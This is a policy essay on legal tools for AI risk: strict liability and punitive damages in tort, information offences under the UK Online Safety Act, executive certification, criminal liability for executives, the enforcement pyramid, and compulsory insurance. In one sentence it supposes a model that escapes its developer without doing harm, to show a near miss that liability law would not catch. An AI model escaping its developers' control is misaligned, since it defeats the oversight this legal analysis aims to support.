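The law professor Gabriel Weil wants private lawsuits to play a large part in reducing AI risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of a longer law review article, he gives two reasons why current US law does not make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create.

The first is that victims generally have to prove negligence. They must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and courts don't count refraining from building or releasing the system as one. Weil would instead apply strict liability to some kinds of harm. US courts already do this for abnormally dangerous activities, and in Noema, Weil compares frontier AI with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

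The second is that much of the expected harm may come from catastrophes too large for any developer to pay for. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger, which would make the company pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens.

Suppose a careless practice has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $20 million, and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is

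0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year.

If the developer could not pay for the catastrophe itself, a court could charge it for that risk through punitive damages when accidents happen. With a 10% chance of an accident each year, the punitive damages for each accident would have to be $100 million ÷ 0.1, or $1 billion, on top of the $20 million in compensation. The developer would then have a reason to give up the practice if a safer one cost less than about $102 million a year.

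The damages depend heavily on the one-in-10,000 figure. If a jury put the risk at one in 1,000, they would be $10 billion, and if it chose one in 100,000, they would be $100 million. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards would send developers a very noisy signal. It also argues that accidents that reveal the risk of a catastrophe may be hard to identify, and that the proposal might violate the constitutional right to due process.

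Weil's proposal would also need major changes in the law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that did not happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubted that OpenAI could be prosecuted for hacking, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. But Calo expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

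Another problem is that companies may work to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. Weil acknowledges this and would tie punitive damages to how closely the two risks are linked. In a reply to a reader, Weil concedes that the scheme would not work well if developers expected few small accidents before a catastrophe.

The scheme would not catch some near misses because the victim, like Hugging Face, chooses not to sue. If a model escapes but does no damage, there is no one to compensate.

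Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law, the law on civil wrongs, mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem of developers putting other people at risk. One advantage of liability is that a legislature need not know in advance which precautions work. But liability depends on accidents, lawsuits and juries' estimates, and Tesla's case took more than six years to reach a verdict, so it is better used to supplement inspections and permits than to replace them.

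### Information offences

An AI law could also include information offences. Prosecutors have used them successfully, and an honest company can comply easily, so the risk of overdeterrence is small. The regulator also needs accurate information to use its other powers. But these offences don't cover a company that openly releases a dangerous model. They also give companies a reason not to look for problems, unless the law requires them to run tests and keep records.

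Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a criminal court can fine a company that fails to answer a formal demand for information from Ofcom. According to Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance*, prison is also possible if the company knowingly or recklessly gives false information, destroys information or encrypts it to prevent Ofcom from understanding it.

The Act also lets Ofcom require a company to name a senior manager when it answers a demand. If the company then commits an information offence, that manager is also guilty if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who did not know they had been named has a defence. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the manager knew about the offence, but they must prove the failure. This is fairer than Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, under which the nominated person must prove their own due diligence.

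Other company officers can be guilty if they consented to an offence, connived in it or allowed it through neglect. Neglect is much easier to prove than consent, so this rule could apply to an executive who never asked what the company was telling Ofcom.

However, once Ofcom has fined a company for an information offence under the Act, prosecutors can no longer charge the company with that offence or charge the named manager with failing to prevent it. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information (Ofcom, 2026). The £30,000 fine ruled out prosecuting the provider for ignoring the demand. A company can therefore protect its manager by paying a fairly small fine. An AI law could avoid this by letting prosecutors charge the manager even after the regulator has fined the company.

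Prosecutions under the Act appear to be rare or non-existent. When a member of the House of Lords asked in February 2026 how many companies had been prosecuted, the minister gave the number of investigations and fines but not the number of prosecutions (Parallel Parliament, *Online Safety Act 2023*, 2026).

Criminal penalties are also hard to enforce against people abroad. Ofcom's *Enforcement of the Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the regulator had sent 197 demands for information to businesses with US addresses by late February 2026. None went through the treaty under which Britain and the United States help each other in criminal cases. Britain can threaten a manager in California with prosecution, but it would need American cooperation to arrest them. Information offences would work best in the country where the developer has its headquarters, which for most leading Western developers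 is the United States.

### Certification by executives

A legislature could also require a chief executive to certify personally that the company has followed the safety rules. California's SB 1047 contained a version of this requirement, a perjury clause, until it was removed in 2024. The most important US precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the Enron scandal, which requires the chief executives and chief financial officers of listed companies to certify their financial reports. They face up to 10 years in prison for knowingly signing a false certificate and up to 20 for doing so wilfully, according to the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*.

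An early prosecution under the criminal provision failed. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the health-care company HealthSouth, went on trial in Alabama over an accounting fraud to which several of the company's finance executives had pleaded guilty. The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* reports that the jury acquitted Scrushy of all charges, although many lawyers had thought the case was ideal. Even when an executive has signed a statement, prosecutors still have to prove that the executive knew it was false.

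The SEC has hardly used its separate civil certification rule, even though civil enforcement should be easier because the rule covers negligence as well as intent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), by Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg, counts fewer than two dozen actions under the rule from 2020 to 2024. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal year 2023 alone. It has never brought a case based only on a negligent certificate, and in nearly all the cases it added the certification claim to a fraud claim. Most of the targets have been executives of small companies.

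This record suggests that regulators will use a certificate mainly to strengthen cases they could have brought without it. It doesn't prove that certification failed, because an executive who has to sign may ask more questions first, and a count of enforcement actions wouldn't include any frauds this prevented.

A certificate would be harder to write for AI than for financial accounts. Accountants have detailed standards and outside auditors, whereas nobody can reliably certify that a powerful model is safe. The certificate should therefore cover facts that an investigator can check, for example that the company ran the required tests, gave the regulator the full results and reported every incident it knew about. A certificate would also avoid the problem at GM, where nobody was responsible for the decision.

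### Wider criminal liability for executives

Some people want to punish executives for dangerous decisions as well as false statements, including Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who previously ran a hair-growth supplement company. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that company fines are often just "another line item", and that executives can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else. He wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release systems that pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore warnings or hide problems. He does not say whether these consequences should be civil or criminal.

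Tsetis writes that being personally and legally responsible for the supplements kept him awake at night and made him want to hear about problems early. This is one executive's experience, and he offers no evidence that this responsibility makes supplement companies safer. But he is right that a fine on the company often does not punish the person who took the risk.

The narrowest version of the offence would punish an executive who knowingly released a model without a required test, or after it had failed one. This resembles the export offence, since prosecutors would mainly have to prove the release, the missing or failed test and the executive's knowledge. It would not cover an executive who deliberately avoided finding out whether the model had passed the required tests.

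A broader offence could punish recklessness, where an executive recognised a serious risk and went ahead anyway. That would cover more of the conduct Tsetis describes, such as ignoring warnings from a safety team. But almost every leading developer has publicly warned that AI could be very dangerous, so a prosecutor could present any release as reckless. Courts would need a standard for how much risk is acceptable, and none exists yet.

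The broadest option is to extend the responsible corporate officer doctrine to AI. Under this doctrine, an officer can be convicted without having known of the violation. It fits simple duties, such as filing an incident report, better than judgements about whether a new model is safe. It could also discourage good people from taking safety jobs, since the head of safety would be an obvious person to prosecute.

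In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch consider convicting the AI system itself when no person is to blame. They find the idea coherent in theory but reject it because it would require radical legal changes. They prefer to expand civil liability and make modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, and they think civil liability is generally the better of the two for harm caused by AI.

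Australia may test the opposite view. In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) reports that the government plans mandatory safety standards for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them. The Sydney lawyer Avinash Singh says the proposed reforms include a failure-to-prevent offence, which could make a company or individual responsible for harm that nobody intended. Singh doubts that criminal law is well suited to behaviour that may be unpredictable. Much will depend on whether a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions.

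### The enforcement pyramid

A legislature can combine these sanctions. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed arranging them in an enforcement pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes how it works. A regulator starts at the base by explaining the rules and trying to persuade the company to comply. If that fails, it moves up to warning letters and civil penalties. Criminal penalties and the loss of a licence are at the top, for the few companies that still refuse.

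A company is more likely to cooperate with a polite request if it knows that the regulator can do something much worse. Braithwaite argued in 1990 that regulators can rely on persuasion when they have both severe penalties and a range of lesser sanctions. The lesser sanctions matter because a regulator whose only sanction is to close a company down will rarely use it, and the company knows this. A regulator that can only send letters can use that power easily, but companies have little reason to fear it.

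Ofcom's work shows the lower levels in practice. In April 2026 it raised concerns about how the file-sharing service Transfer.it dealt with images of child sexual abuse. The provider improved its risk assessment and began detecting known images automatically, so Ofcom took no further action, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. The pornography provider in the earlier example introduced age checks only after Ofcom opened a formal case.

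But Britain's Online Safety Act departs from the top of the pyramid by making prosecution an alternative to a fine rather than the next step after it. Ayres and Braithwaite would have the regulator fine a company first and prosecute if it still refused to comply. Under the Act, a fine for withholding information rules out prosecution for the same failure. To keep prosecution available, Ofcom has to issue a provisional notice, then a final decision with a deadline, and wait for the company to miss the deadline, all without imposing a fine.

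Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation*, cites the 2016 review of corporate deterrence by Schell-Busey and colleagues as evidence that the approach works. The review supports combining several measures, which fits the pyramid, but it doesn't show that a regulator should apply them in the pyramid's order. Braithwaite also acknowledges, in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (2005), that the harshest sanctions, at the top of the pyramid, are expensive. A regulator with a few dozen staff may not be able to threaten a trillion-dollar company convincingly.

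The enforcement pyramid partly suits frontier AI, because a regulator would deal with the same few developers year after year and could remember which ones had cooperated. Its weakness is that it assumes the regulator has time to escalate. The regulator can start with a letter when a report is late or a safety framework is poorly written, but if a model is about to cause serious harm, the regulator needs to suspend it at once.

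Current US arrangements have few of the middle and upper steps. In late September 2026, leaders of several of the biggest AI companies signed an accord at the White House, committing to internal risk controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Tsetis points out that the accord is voluntary. SB 53 adds a small civil penalty, but it creates no criminal offence for the worst cases and gives California no specific power to suspend a model. A developer that ignores both persuasion and the fine can still be sued under other laws, though this may take years.

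### Harms too large for any fine

Fines and damages can't fully deter a developer from risking a catastrophe whose harm would exceed everything the developer could pay. This is the deterrence trap on a much larger scale. Prison has a similar limit, since an executive can serve only one life sentence, however many people die. The worst catastrophes might also leave no court to impose a penalty.

One response is compulsory insurance. Weil would require developers to carry more of it as their models become more dangerous, a proposal listed among the topics of Weil's February 2026 talk (Harvard College, 2026). A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it. This would give a second, probably more cautious party a say in the release, which helps if the developer's leaders underestimate the risk. But the insurer would still have to estimate the danger of something that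 has never happened.

Nuclear power offers a more developed model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for certain critical accidents, up to a limit, and requiring them to carry insurance. Only the developer would be liable, not its suppliers or customers, which reduces litigation and makes the risk easier to insure. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. The proposed limit would be well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, so victims would receive more than they would without the scheme.

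Beyond that limit, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium based on their risk. In the earlier example of a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the premium would be $100 million a year. Under Weil's scheme, the developer would pay the same amount on average, but as $1 billion after an accident that happens about once in ten years. The government could collect the premium before any accident happened, and reduce it when the developer adopted better safeguards. But officials would have to estimate the risk, which is no easier for them than for a jury, and companies would lobby them for low premiums.

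No insurance payout can compensate for human extinction, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats existential risks as obviously uninsurable in the commercial market. A premium could still make dangerous development more expensive, but a developer that expected enormous profits might pay it. For these risks, the law has to act before a model is trained or released, by requiring tests and inspections and giving regulators the power to refuse permission. Criminal penalties can support those rules by punishing a developer that ignores a refusal. Prosecutors would then only need to prove that the company knowingly did what it had no permission to do, much as in a chip smuggling case.
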